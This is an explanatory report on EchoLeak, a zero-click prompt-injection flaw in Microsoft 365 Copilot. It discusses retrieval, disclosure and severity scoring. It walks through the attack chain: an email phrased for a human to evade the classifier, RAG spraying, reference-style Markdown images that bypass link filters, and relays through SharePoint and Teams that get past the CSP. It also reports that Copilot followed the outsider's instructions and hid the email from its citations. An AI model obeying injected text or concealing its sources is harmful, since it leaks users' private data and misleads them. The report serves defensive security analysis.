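# EchoLeak and the risk of zero-click prompt injection in government copilots

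## How Microsoft 365 Copilot works and what prompt injection is

EchoLeak was a security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the paid assistant that answers questions from a user's own mail, files, chats and calendar. It let an outsider take internal data from an organisation by sending one email, which the recipient did not have to open. Aim Labs, Aim Security's research department, found the flaw and published it in June 2025, after Microsoft had repaired it. The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2025-32711. On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) reported three more ways to take data out of the same product without a click.

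US government bodies, the House of Representatives among them, took up Copilot during the same period, and receiving mail from strangers is part of their work. How far that exposes them depends on some ordinary details of the product, starting with what Copilot searches and ending with what a browser does when it displays the answer. (The consumer chatbot that Microsoft also calls Copilot is a separate product.)

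### From the question to the answer

Suppose a budget officer types "summarise this week's mail on the budget" into Copilot. The language model cannot do this by itself, because it produces text by predicting what comes next from the text so far, and it was not trained on the officer's mail. The software around the model must first find the mail and give it to the model along with the request. Microsoft calls this step grounding in its architecture documentation. Researchers usually call it retrieval, and call the whole design retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

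Copilot retrieves information through Microsoft Graph. Sanfilippo's *Copilot for Microsoft 365 Architecture* describes the Graph as a set of services and programming interfaces that give access to an organisation's documents, emails, calendar, Teams conversations and meeting transcripts. Copilot searches it with the officer's own permissions, so it cannot use personnel files that she cannot open. According to a current Microsoft help page, a control named Work IQ lets users choose whether Copilot may refer to work data at all. It is on by default for Copilot licence holders.

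Microsoft has not published how the search chooses its passages. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), Aim Labs' own account of the flaw, assumes for simplicity that it uses a common method. Software converts each passage into a point in a mathematical space where texts of similar meaning lie close together, and the search returns the passages nearest to the question. If Copilot works in roughly this way, a question about the budget can bring up an email about the budget, whoever sent it. The permission check does not prevent this, because it determines whether the officer may read a message, and she may read a stranger's message in her own mailbox.

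Copilot next assembles the context, which is everything the model receives for one answer. It includes Microsoft's system instructions, the officer's question, the earlier turns of the conversation and the retrieved passages. According to Ravia, it can also include details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation. Copilot sends the context to the model, which writes a summary. Copilot then returns the summary to the app and stores the exchange in the officer's chat history.

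Her browser then displays the answer. It arrives as plain text with formatting marks, which the page converts into headings, links and pictures.

### Why the model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

One of the retrieved emails may come from outside the organisation and contain a sentence phrased as an instruction. In older kinds of software, engineers can reliably prevent such a sentence from being run as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, uses databases as the comparison. In an SQL injection attack (SQL is the language of database commands), somebody types a command into a web form and the database runs it. Developers stop this with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database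 can never interpret the text as a command.

A language model has no such separation. It receives the system instructions, the question and the stranger's email as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. It predicts the next token from the whole sequence, and David C writes that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'".

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, naming it after SQL injection. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a note on Aim Labs' findings, Willison (2025) drew the parallel again, explaining that the system concatenates everything and the model then cannot consider where a given token came from. David C agrees about the mechanism but thinks the comparison is dangerous because of what readers will infer from the name. Parameterised queries fix SQL injection,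 and an engineer who hears the comparison will expect a similar fix for prompt injection. David C seems right to worry about this, since nobody has built an equivalent for English prose, and he expects that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated.

Developers can still make attacks less likely to succeed. They train models to prioritize the operator's instructions, label outside text as such, and run classifiers that try to detect an attack before it reaches the model. Microsoft uses several of these methods and describes them as probabilistic, meaning that they reduce the chance of a successful attack but may not stop every one (Microsoft, 2025). It also calls the problem an "inherent risk" of how current models work. In separate guidance, Microsoft tells developers to design their systems on the assumption that some attacks will succeed. Microsoft and its critics therefore agree that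 current models have no reliable boundary between instructions and outside text.

Indirect prompt injection exploits that absence. The attacker places instructions in content that the model will later process, such as an email, a shared document or a web page, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. Microsoft calls this a cross-prompt injection attack (XPIA). David C gives the example of a CV containing hidden text that tells the recruiter's software to approve it for interview. Microsoft notes that white text on a white background is hidden from a human reader, but the text doesn't have to be hidden, and a plain text file works just as well.

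The attacker in such a case has no account with the budget officer's employer and no access to its Graph, but Copilot processes the attacker's text with the officer's access. Security engineers call a privileged program that an unprivileged person can steer in this way a confused deputy. Developers can fix the flaw in an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that language models are "inherently confusable".

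### Jailbreaks are a different problem

In a jailbreak, users trick their own assistant into producing output that the vendor has forbidden, for example by typing a role-play scenario. Willison's example is a recipe for napalm, where the main harm is embarrassment to the vendor. In an indirect injection, someone else attacks the user. Microsoft rates indirect attacks as the greater risk because they can give an outsider access to privileged information.

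Writers often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking. Even *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a careful case study, gives the "DAN" jailbreak of ChatGPT as an example right after defining indirect injection. Willison finds that developers who take prompt injection to mean jailbreaking tend to dismiss it as irrelevant to them. An agency that tested Copilot only by having its own staff type inappropriate requests would learn nothing about its exposure to attacks in outside email.

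Many successful injections do no damage, such as an email that makes the assistant write a summary in rhyme. Microsoft treats an injection as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, for instance when data leaves the organisation or the assistant takes an action the user did not intend.

### Three conditions for data theft

Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, posted five days after Aim Labs published EchoLeak, that an assistant is open to data theft through prompt injection when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and some way of communicating with the outside world. An attacker can then put instructions in the untrusted content, have the model pick out the private data, and receive it through the outside connection.

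A mail assistant necessarily has access to private data, since customers pay for it to search that data. It also takes in untrusted content, because anyone who knows an email address can send text to that mailbox. An agency could in principle keep outside mail away from Copilot, but the officer's summary would then leave out every contractor's quotation and every letter from the public, and she would have to read those herself. Turning Work IQ off would stop Copilot from referring to her mail and files, so it could no longer answer the question she asked.

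Summarising a week's mail requires no contact with a stranger's server, so a designer can try to block such contact and keep the product mostly as useful. Willison lists more than a dozen AI products in which researchers demonstrated this kind of theft between April 2023 and February 2025. He reports that almost all the vendors fixed the problem promptly, usually by closing the particular route by which data left, though the injection itself remained possible. This approach is weak because data can leave by many routes. Any feature that sends a web request can provide one, including a feature that only loads a picture or offers a link.

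### How a picture can carry data out

Language models commonly format their answers in Markdown, a plain-text notation in which asterisks produce bold type and a pattern of brackets produces a link. An image uses the same pattern with an exclamation mark in front. The brackets contain only the picture's web address, so a browser that displays the answer has to fetch the picture from whatever server is at that address, which it does immediately and without asking for permission.

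A web address can include text after the server's name, and the server receives that text with the request and can log it. Suppose an injected instruction leads the model to write an image address that names the attacker's server and ends with a budget figure from another email in the context. When the officer's browser requests the image, it sends the figure to the attacker's server. Willison calls this technique Markdown exfiltration. The image doesn't need to exist, and the officer would notice at most what Reddy and Gujral compare to a broken image. Microsoft points out that an attacker can have the data encoded first, and that the data can also go before the server's name, as a subdomain.

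Browsers have a standard defence against unwanted requests, the Content Security Policy (CSP). A web page's CSP lists the hosts from which the browser may load images and other resources. The rule for images is called img-src, and MDN's *CSP*, a reference page for web developers, dates its availability across browsers to August 2016. If the answer contains an image on a host that the list omits, the browser does not request the image, so the budget figure is not sent. This outcome does not depend on the model. Microsoft calls such defences deterministic and prefers them where it can build them, because they work even after an injection has succeeded.

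The protection this list gives depends on its entries. In Ravia's reproduction, Copilot's list had about thirty different entries at the time of EchoLeak. Several were wildcards that allowed every host under a domain, including domains for SharePoint, Teams and Bing, and Willison called the list "pretty wide". No entry was narrower than a host, so the browser could check where a request was going first but not where the data would end up. A permitted host that fetches outside addresses on request can relay the data elsewhere, and EchoLeak used such a relay to get data out. The image rule also does not apply to links, which send nothing until someone clicks them.

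### Zero-click attacks and the record before 2025

An attack is zero-click if it works without the victim opening, clicking or approving anything from the attacker. Someone still has to use Copilot, and Reddy and Gujral's model of the attack assumes an employee who does so at least occasionally during normal work. An ordinary question is enough, such as the budget officer's request for a summary. Training could not teach her to avoid the attack, because she has done nothing careless.

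Researchers had demonstrated prompt injection against Microsoft's AI assistants before EchoLeak. Ravia undersells this work by presenting EchoLeak as the first zero-click vulnerability in a major AI application, as do Reddy and Gujral, who write that earlier prompt injections were "largely considered theoretical". *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea of indirect prompt injection and showed that invisible text on a web page could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat when a user had it open beside the page. It also named email as a likely delivery route, more than two years before EchoLeak. Also in 2023, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that Bing Chat would load images without a click, a flaw that Microsoft then fixed. His next attack, which he describes in Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot*, used a malicious email or document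 to make Microsoft 365 Copilot search for further mail, including login codes, and write what it found in invisible characters inside a link.

The user had to click that link. Ravia's claim to a first rests on differences like this one, and on the limits of earlier attacks, in which the user had pointed the chatbot at the malicious content or the attacker could extract only very restricted data. Rehberger reported his full attack to Microsoft in February 2024 and published it that August. It had stopped working by July, and Microsoft did not reply when he asked what it had changed.

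## How the EchoLeak attack worked

Microsoft 365 Copilot had several safeguards by January 2025, when Aim Labs had a working attack. Microsoft ran a classifier to catch injected instructions and a filter to remove outside links from answers. A Content Security Policy limited the hosts from which the browser could load images, and source references showed users which documents an answer drew on. EchoLeak got past all of these with one text-only email. Ravia counts three distinct vulnerabilities in the main version of the attack and mentions others that Aim Labs found. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the researchers spent about three months reverse-engineering the product.

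### An email addressed to a person

A classifier here is a program that has learned from examples to label text as suspicious or harmless. It would probably have flagged an email that greeted Copilot by name and told it to ignore its instructions, as Reddy and Gujral assume. Aim Labs instead addressed its email to the employee, phrased the instructions as though a human would carry them out, and never mentioned Copilot, AI or assistants.

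The classifier did not block the email, and the model followed the instructions in it even though they didn't mention the model by name.

Ravia blames a shortage of realistic training examples, since injections can come in any topic, tone or language. More examples would probably help a classifier catch more attacks, but ordinary office mail is also full of requests, which would still be hard to tell from injections. A contractor who writes "please check these figures against your plan and send me the total" is asking a person to combine outside and inside information. The same sentence works as an injection if a model acts on it without the reader's knowledge. A classifier strict enough to stop every such sentence would also withhold much of the budget officer's real mail. Ravia calls detecting such an email difficult, "though not completely unattainable". Nobody outside Microsoft can say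 how close the classifier came to catching this email.

### Making Copilot retrieve the email

After the email got past the classifier, Copilot still had to retrieve it from a full mailbox for the attack to work. An attacker could study the target and guess what its staff would ask about, but Ravia expected this to give a poor retrieval rate. He assumed a search that represents passages and questions as points, and returns the passages whose points are nearest to the question's.

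Suppose the software describes every text with only two numbers, the first for how much the text concerns staff matters and the second for how much it concerns money. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two arrows drawn from the origin to the two points. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If every arrow has length 1, the calculation is short: multiply the two first numbers, multiply the two second numbers, and add the results. With invented numbers for three questions and three passages, the similarities are these:

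| Question | Passage on leave (1, 0) | Passage on travel claims (0.8, 0.6) | Passage on budgets (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How do I apply for leave?" (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.28 |
| "What can I claim for a work trip?" (0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| "What did we spend last quarter?" (0.28, 0.96) | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.96 |

If the search returns every passage that scores at least 0.95, an attacker who sends only the passage on leave reaches the officer only when she asks about leave. Sending all three passages lets the attacker reach her whichever question she asks. A real system uses hundreds or thousands of numbers per text. It probably also returns only the few best matches, in which case the attacker's passage must compete with the genuine leave policy.

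Ravia calls the technique RAG spraying. An attacker can send many emails, each occupying one point, or a single very long email that the search software cuts into passages, each with its own point. Aim Labs chose the long email and filled it with sections presented as complete guides to common office subjects, such as onboarding new staff, HR questions and leaves of absence. The researchers repeated the full attack instructions in every section because the search may return one passage without the rest of the email.

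Aim Labs had first considered a cleverer method, which relied on the program that turns text into points being separate from the model that writes the answer. The two can respond differently to the same text, so Ravia proposed altering the instructions slightly, by adding random characters or replacing an "s" with a "5", so that the model could still follow them but their point would move. Many altered copies could then cover the space without plausible headings. Aim Labs tried this on OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, which turns text into points, and found that the cosine similarity between a text and its altered copy could be as low as 0.7.

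A score of 0.7 is lower than it looks on the table's scale. Ravia notes that the phrases "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science" scored higher with the same program, so a few odd characters could move a text further from its original than those two unrelated phrases are from each other. But 0.7 was at the low end of what the researchers saw. The test also measured only the text's position, so it was still a theory that the model would understand every altered copy.

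Aim Labs also could not use the test directly against Copilot, because Microsoft has not published how Copilot's retrieval works. Aim Labs did not know which program Copilot used for this step, or whether it used one at all, so it could not compute where an altered copy would land and used ordinary headings instead. Ravia reports that the headings were enough to make Copilot retrieve the email for questions on various topics. Zenity Labs, the research group of another AI security company, says the first version of the attack worked when a user asked about earnings reports, and that other questions were added later.

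### The link filter and the second way to write a link

Suppose the budget officer asks how to apply for leave, and Copilot retrieves the stranger's passage together with the real policy. The passage tells Copilot to take the most sensitive item available and put it in a web address. Copilot could not email the item to the attacker because, as Reddy and Gujral point out, it did not send emails on its own. Its only output was the answer on the officer's screen, so the data had to leave through that answer.

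Aim Labs began with a link to the attacker's server that had the stolen item at the end of its address. If the officer clicked it, her browser would send the item to that server. Microsoft had anticipated this, and Copilot removed Markdown links to outside sites from the chat before a user could click them.

Copilot's filter recognised the usual form of a Markdown link, in which the web address directly follows the clickable words. It missed the reference style, in which the clickable words carry a short label, like a footnote marker, and a separate line elsewhere in the text gives the address. The page that displays the answer turns both forms into the same link. Ravia lists several variants that the filter also missed.

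The safety filter recognized fewer forms of link than the software that displayed them. Both were ordinary software, and the failure had little to do with language models. Willison credits Microsoft for limiting links to approved internal targets at all, and thinks it forgot the lesser-known form. Unlike a classifier, this kind of filter can be made complete, because Markdown has a finite set of rules.

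At this stage, the attack still required the officer to click a link. It resembled Rehberger's attack from the year before, which also began with an email and ended with a link.

### From a link to an image

The attack used an image so that the user did not have to click a link. Copilot filtered Markdown images the same way it filtered links, and it also missed images written in the reference style. The model could therefore write an image whose address contained the stolen item.

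The Content Security Policy blocked this version because the attacker's server was not on Microsoft's list of permitted hosts. Aim Labs therefore had to find a host on the list that would contact the attacker's server in the browser's place.

### The relays in SharePoint and Teams

The list permitted every host under the main domain of SharePoint, Microsoft's service for shared documents and internal websites. Each customer's sites sit on a host under that domain, and an attacker can become a customer too. The browser could therefore load pictures from sites the attacker controlled as well as from the agency's own sites.

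Besides owning a permitted site, the attacker needed something on it that would read the stolen item from the image request and pass it on. SharePoint Online no longer lets developers run their own code on its servers, and it does not pass the extra text in a web address to Power Automate, Microsoft's tool for automating tasks. After a long search, Aim Labs found a built-in SharePoint function that fetches material from an outside address for a page to embed. When the browser requested an image from SharePoint, SharePoint's server requested the outside address named in that request. This address belonged to the attacker and contained the stolen item.

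The browser contacted only servers on its list, because a Microsoft server made the second request. But the route through SharePoint worked only if the victim had signed in to SharePoint and accepted the attacker's invitation to the site. An employee might well ignore a stranger's invitation, and training could warn employees against accepting one.

Aim Labs then found a similar function in Microsoft Teams, whose hosts were also on the list. Reddy and Gujral describe it as a preview interface. It fetched an outside address in the same way, and the victim did not have to accept an invitation or do anything else.

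Willison calls the Teams address an "open redirect", but a redirect tells the browser to request another address itself. According to Ravia, the browser would not follow a redirect here because it was expecting an image. The attack needed a server that would fetch the outside address for the browser, a flaw called server-side request forgery. Reddy and Gujral also use that category but leave open whether the attacker would see the request come from Microsoft's servers or from the victim's own internet address. If Ravia's account is right, the request came from Microsoft's servers.

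If an agency investigated a theft, its network records would show the officer's computer contacting Teams, as it does all day, but not the attacker's server. Blocking that server at the agency's firewall would have had no effect, and blocking Teams would have cut off a service staff use for their work.

Other allow lists have since shown the same weakness. In January 2026, Willison reported that the policy of an email assistant, Superhuman AI, allowed images from a Google host. Google Forms runs on that host and stores any text sent in a request, so an attacker's form could collect the contents of dozens of emails. A later attack on Copilot relayed data through Bing's image search, according to SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise*.

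### An answer that did not name its source

Copilot normally cites the documents it used for an answer. A careful officer who saw a stranger's email cited as a source for the leave policy might have opened it and become suspicious. The EchoLeak email told its "recipient" never to refer to it, giving compliance as the reason, and Copilot left it out of the citations.

This safeguard failed because it depended on the model, which the attacker was already steering. If the surrounding software had itself listed the retrieved passages beside every answer, an instruction in the email could not have removed any of them from the list. The list would have appeared too late to prevent the theft, since the browser requests the image while it displays the answer, but it could have helped the officer report the theft afterwards.

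### What "LLM scope violation" means

Ravia regards the most important part of the attack as the sentence in the email that told its reader to take the most sensitive information from the surrounding context, rather than any of these bypasses. The email came from outside the organisation, but the sentence referred to material from inside it. Aim Labs calls this an LLM scope violation, meaning that instructions from an untrusted source make the model attend to trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent.

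Ravia compares the attack to an old problem in Unix operating systems. A Unix program marked "suid", short for "set user ID", runs with the rights of its owner, often the administrator, no matter who starts it. Ordinary users rely on such a program to change their passwords because they have no right to edit the password file themselves. If the program has a flaw, a user or another program with few rights can exploit it to reach protected files. In Ravia's comparison, the email corresponds to the program with few rights, the language model to the suid program, and the officer's mail and files to the protected files.

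Security engineers call this arrangement a confused deputy, meaning a privileged program that an unprivileged party steers. Ravia's own comparison is close to a standard illustration of one. Willison doubts that the pattern is new or needs its own term. He attributes it to a familiar problem, that a model cannot take into account where its tokens came from. Ravia himself says that EchoLeak fits best under indirect prompt injection in the list of AI risks kept by OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, but he argues that defenders need finer categories.

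"Scope violation" is a narrower term than "indirect prompt injection" or "confused deputy". An email that makes Copilot write a summary in rhyme is an indirect prompt injection, but it is not a scope violation in Ravia's sense because it uses nothing private. A confused deputy might delete a file or send a message, while a scope violation concerns the use of data. The term therefore refers to the injections that can lead to data theft. Defenders who use it can ask whether text from outside has influenced what the system does with data from inside, a question that does not depend on suspicious wording.

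That question is harder to answer than the definition suggests, because when Copilot summarises a week of mail, the model processes outside and inside messages together, and each can affect what it writes about the others. Users also seldom give explicit consent. If the contractor asks the officer to compare a quotation with her plan, and she asks Copilot to deal with the message, she may want it to combine the outside request with inside data, which the definition treats as a violation. Goldman instead describes the flaw as one that lets an attacker trick the model into going beyond what it is authorised to access or expose. That description is less precise, since Copilot was allowed to read the data and never exceeded the officer's permissions.

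Ravia defends naming subtypes with an example from older software. A buffer overflow occurs when a program writes more data into an area of memory than the area can hold. Engineers gave a separate name, stack overflow, to overflows in a region called the stack. Ravia thinks this distinction was important for inventing the "stack canary", a known value placed in the path of the overflow so that the program can notice when something has overwritten it. The example works less well for language models, because a canary depends on the layout of memory determining where an overflow must pass, and a model's context has no such place through which outside influence must travel.

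Aim also had a commercial reason to name a category, because it was selling a guardrail against scope violations, though this does not make the category wrong. The category adds little to "confused deputy" as an explanation of EchoLeak, and Willison is right that the mechanism was known. It is more useful for specifying a defence, because it requires tracking where data came from, which a classifier that reads only the wording of an email does not do.

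### What an attacker could take

According to Ravia, the attack could take anything in the model's context when it answered, including the chat history. If the officer discussed an unpublished budget with Copilot in the morning and asked about leave in the same conversation after lunch, the attacker's passage on leave could extract details of the budget. Ravia says the attack worked both in a single exchange and in longer conversations.

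The attacker instructed the model to select whatever was most sensitive, so they did not need to know what data was available to it. According to Ravia, Copilot used OpenAI's GPT-4 at the time, and the model's skill at following complicated instructions was essential to the attack.

The attack could expose only material that Copilot had brought into the context, which excluded anything the officer had no permission to open. Some accounts suggest that it could reach further. Goldman writes of Copilot "digging into internal files" on the email's instructions, and Reddy and Gujral say the email could force Copilot to access them. In Ravia's account, the officer's question triggers the retrieval, and Copilot then follows the injected instructions in choosing what to take from the results. Rehberger's 2024 attack was stronger in this respect because its email could also direct what Copilot searched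 for, as Embrace The Red shows. Ravia does not report such a step for EchoLeak.

He claims a "complete compromise" of the integrity of Copilot's data. Security engineers use "integrity" to mean protection against unauthorised changes, and nothing in the published attack chain altered a file or a message. The attack broke confidentiality, and only for the contents of one context at a time. That could still be serious, because the search had just filled the context with material relevant to the officer's current work.

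### Whether EchoLeak was the first of its kind

Ravia's boldest claim to priority is that EchoLeak was the first practical attack on a language-model application that an adversary could weaponise. The record before 2025 does not support this, because most parts of the chain had appeared in earlier attacks, and one attack from 2023 had nearly the same structure.

Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard* describes that attack. Bard, Google's chatbot, had just gained access to users' mail and documents. Rehberger put instructions in a Google document that led Bard to write an image address containing part of the conversation. Google's Content Security Policy blocked requests to his server but permitted all hosts under two broad Google domains. Google's Apps Script service lets customers run small programs on those domains. Rehberger wrote one that copied the text of each incoming request into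 his own document, so the image request delivered the data to him. He already described the image loading as "zero click". Google told him in October 2023, a month after his report, that it had fixed the flaw. Google had left the policy unchanged, and he inferred that it now filtered data out of image addresses.

According to Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*, Microsoft appeared to fix the image flaw in that chatbot in June 2023 with a policy that permitted images from four Bing hosts. The list of permitted hosts for Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025 was far longer. The two products are separate, but the comparison shows how much such a list can grow when it has to serve a whole office suite.

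In 2024, the security researcher Michael Bargury demonstrated another attack, which Willison describes in *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot*. Hidden text in an email took control of Copilot when the user asked it to summarise the message, but the attack could extract data only if the user clicked a link. Zenity Labs also claimed that year that an outsider could take control of a person's Copilot by sending a single email, Teams message or calendar invitation.

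Ravia's narrower claim, based on the limits of earlier attacks, is better supported. In the Bard demonstration, the user brought the document into the conversation, and the instructions asked only for the conversation's first twenty words, though an attacker could presumably have asked for more. EchoLeak combined an email that Copilot found by itself with an image that loaded automatically, and it could draw on the whole context. Zenity Labs, a competitor of Aim, says researchers had known the techniques for 12 to 24 months, but it credits EchoLeak with the first demonstrated bypass of image filtering in Microsoft 365 Copilot. EchoLeak could fairly be described as the first published zero-click theft of data from Microsoft 365 Copilot.

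### How far "zero-click" is accurate

The term "zero-click" comes from attacks on mobile phones. Adir Gruss, Aim Security's chief technology officer, told Goldman that his team had found the equivalent for AI agents. In a typical zero-click attack, the phone processes an incoming message automatically, even if the owner is asleep. EchoLeak seems to have worked the same way, since Goldman reports that Copilot scans a user's mail in the background and then follows the hidden instructions.

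Ravia's technical account contradicts this. Copilot might index an email when it arrived so that a search could find it later, but the model received the text only after the user asked something that led the search to it. The officer therefore had to take part, if only by using the product as intended. TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent* sensibly says that the theft needed "(almost)" no interaction from the user. Checkmarx, a software security company, calls it a "true zero-click attack" because the user only asked a question and clicked nothing.

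Both descriptions are defensible, but Ravia goes too far when he says that the attack did not rely on specific user behaviour. The user had to ask a question close enough to one of the email's topics, which is why Aim Labs put so much work into making the email cover a wide range of topics.

Because the attack depended on an employee asking Copilot a question, frequent users were more at risk than people who rarely used it, and an employee who never used it would have lost nothing. The attacker could not choose when the theft happened and might have had to wait weeks. These limits would have mattered less against a large organisation, because the attacker could send the same email to hundreds of people and needed only one of them to ask about leave.

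How often the attack would have succeeded is unknown. Ravia shows that it could work, but he gives no count of questions asked, emails retrieved or items received. Reddy and Gujral worked only from public information and did not reproduce the attack. For it to succeed, Copilot had to retrieve the email, the classifier had to miss it, and the model had to follow the instructions and write a correct address. As an illustration, if each of these four uncertain steps succeeded 80 per cent of the time, independently, the attack would succeed about 41 per cent of the time. Rehberger needed ten attempts to find instructions that Bard would follow, and Aim Labs has not published how many it needed for Copilot.

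## How EchoLeak was reported, scored and repaired

Aim Labs had a working attack in January 2025, and the public first heard of it on 11 June. For most of that time, Copilot remained vulnerable and its customers had no way of knowing. Nearly all the public information about those months comes from Aim.

### From January to June 2025

Gruss told Goldman that Aim found the flaw in January and contacted the Microsoft Security Response Center, which investigates reported flaws in Microsoft's products. Microsoft attempted a fix in April. In May it found more security problems around the flaw, and Aim held back its research until Microsoft had dealt with them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* dates the final patch to May. Reddy and Gujral give the same month, citing Aim, and describe a server-side fix, meaning that Microsoft changed its own servers and customers installed nothing.

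Microsoft confirmed the report and the repair in its statement to Goldman but gave no date for either. It supplied two dates for the CVE record, which GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, reproduces in full.

| Date in 2025 | Event | Who gave the date |
|---|---|---|
| January | Aim finds the flaw and reports it to Microsoft | Aim |
| 9 April | Microsoft reserves the CVE number | Microsoft |
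| April | Microsoft attempts a first fix | Aim |
| May | Microsoft finds further problems | Aim |
| May | Microsoft completes the server-side fix | Aim, according to Reddy and Gujral |
| 11 June | Microsoft publishes its advisory and Aim its research | Both |

The April reservation is consistent with Gruss's account but only weakly supports it, because vendors often reserve CVE numbers in batches before deciding which flaw gets which number. The copy of Ravia's report that Cato Networks now hosts is dated 31 May, which could make the disclosure seem earlier than it was. Goldman's article is timestamped 8 a.m. US Eastern time on 11 June, more than an hour before the CVE record went public.

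Gruss counted five months and called that "on the (very) high side". If Microsoft finished in May, the repair took about four months. He blamed the flaw's novelty, because Aim had to wait while the right Microsoft teams got involved and learned how it worked. Google had taken about a month to fix the similar flaw in Bard. Reddy and Gujral write of "emergency patches", which is hard to reconcile with their own timeline.

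Aim stayed silent during the repair, which is normal practice. Publishing earlier would have given attackers a method that still worked. But the silence kept customers from deciding for themselves how to respond. An agency that knew of the flaw in February could have suspended Copilot until May.

### Why the two severity scores differ

Microsoft rated EchoLeak critical, with a score of 9.3 out of 10. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US standards agency NIST, rated it high, with a score of 7.5. Both used version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), in which an analyst grades eight components and a formula turns the list of grades, called a vector, into a number.

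| Component | What it measures | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Where the attacker must be | Network | Network |
| Attack complexity | Whether success needs special conditions | Low | Low |
| Privileges required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None | None |
| User interaction | Whether somebody else must take part | None | None |
| Scope | Whether the harm crosses into another security domain | Changed | Unchanged |
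| Confidentiality | Loss of secrecy | High | High |
| Integrity | Unauthorised changes to data | Low | None |
| Availability | Loss of service | None | None |

The first four grades give an exploitability score of 3.9 in both cases. The impact score is 4.7 with Microsoft's grades and 3.6 with the NVD's. When the scope is unchanged, the formula adds the two scores, so the NVD's total is 3.9 + 3.6 = 7.5. When the scope changes, the formula gives impact more weight and also multiplies the sum by 1.08, so Microsoft's total is (3.9 + 4.7) × 1.08, or 9.3. Scope accounts for 1.1 points of the 1.8-point difference, and integrity for 0.7.

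NIST published its reasons in *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation* (2025), a table comparing its grades with Microsoft's. Its reason on scope was "No identification of security boundaries being crossed", and it used the same wording for eleven other Microsoft flaws in the table. NIST seems to have been responding to terse advisories more than judging Copilot. Microsoft's public description of EchoLeak is a single sentence, which attributes the flaw to "Ai command injection" and mentions neither email nor the browser. The change history in ICS-CSIRT's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) suggests that the NVD analysed the entry around 10 July. A link to Aim's research appeared there only on 4 August, so the analysts may not have used Aim's account.

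Microsoft has the better case on scope, because the officer's mail and files sit in services with their own access rules, and a flaw in Copilot let a stranger obtain data from them. The NVD's integrity rating is more convincing since the attack only took data, though Microsoft may have counted the attacker's influence over Copilot's answer. Combining Microsoft's scope rating with the NVD's integrity rating gives a score of 8.6, which is high rather than critical.

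Both vectors also rate user interaction as "none", although the attack needed the officer to ask Copilot a question. If her question counted as user interaction and the other grades stayed the same, Microsoft's score would be 8.2 and the NVD's would be 6.5. CVSS has no grade for ordinary use of a product that would have happened without the attack.

Microsoft seems to score this type of flaw by a template. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) shows that a later information leak in Copilot received the same scoring vector as EchoLeak, including the supplementary grade of "unproven" for exploit code maturity. That grade is odd for EchoLeak, since Aim had given Microsoft a working attack in January.

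### A CVE with nothing to install

Administrators normally check a CVE entry to learn which versions of a program have a flaw and which update fixes it. EchoLeak's entry has a dash instead of a version number and is tagged "exclusively-hosted-service", a tag Microsoft uses when customers don't need to do anything.

Until recently, such a flaw would probably have had no CVE entry. Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022) cites a 2019 rule that allowed CVE numbers for cloud flaws if customers or other parties had to act. Researchers objected to the resulting lack of disclosure. According to TechTarget, the security company Tenable complained that Microsoft had patched a cloud flaw without notifying it. In *Toward greater transparency* (2024), Microsoft promised to issue CVEs for critical cloud flaws whether or not customers had to act. That promise would not have covered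 EchoLeak if Microsoft had rated it high, as the NVD did, rather than critical.

The new entries are easy to miss. Microsoft offered customers a way to filter them out, reasoning that not everyone wants to spend time on flaws that need no action. An agency that uses the filter would not see EchoLeak in its list. Microsoft's wording also discourages customers from looking further. For several other cloud flaws in May 2025, TechBriefly's *Microsoft confirms critical cloud vulnerabilities* (2025) quotes the company's standard sentence: "There is no action for users of this service to take." According to heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*, Microsoft likewise published the EchoLeak advisory only for transparency. Microsoft issued eight more cloud CVEs of this kind in May 2026, and Security Point Break (2026) objected that customers still have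 to deal with their own configurations and exposed data.

That objection applies to EchoLeak. Only Microsoft could install the repair, and the advisory arrived after the exposure had ended. An agency could then only check whether anyone had used the flaw against it, or reduce the number of files each employee could open before the next flaw appeared.

Customers cannot inspect the repair either. Microsoft did not tell Goldman which steps of the attack chain it had blocked, and it was still adding "defense-in-depth measures" in June. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips reference-style links and embedded images from content that arrives from outside, but they cite no source. After Aim published its research, an agency could have tried the same attack on one of its own mailboxes. If no data left the mailbox, the agency would have learned that this version no longer worked, but not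 whether a slightly different email or another relay would work.

Automated tools for ranking flaws work poorly when there is no repair for users to install. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. According to GCVE, the EPSS estimate for EchoLeak in November 2026, about eighteen months after the repair, was 7.2 per cent, higher than for 94 per cent of listed flaws. An agency that sorted its work by this number would have put EchoLeak near the top, even though it had nothing to patch.

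### Whether an administrator could have prevented the attack

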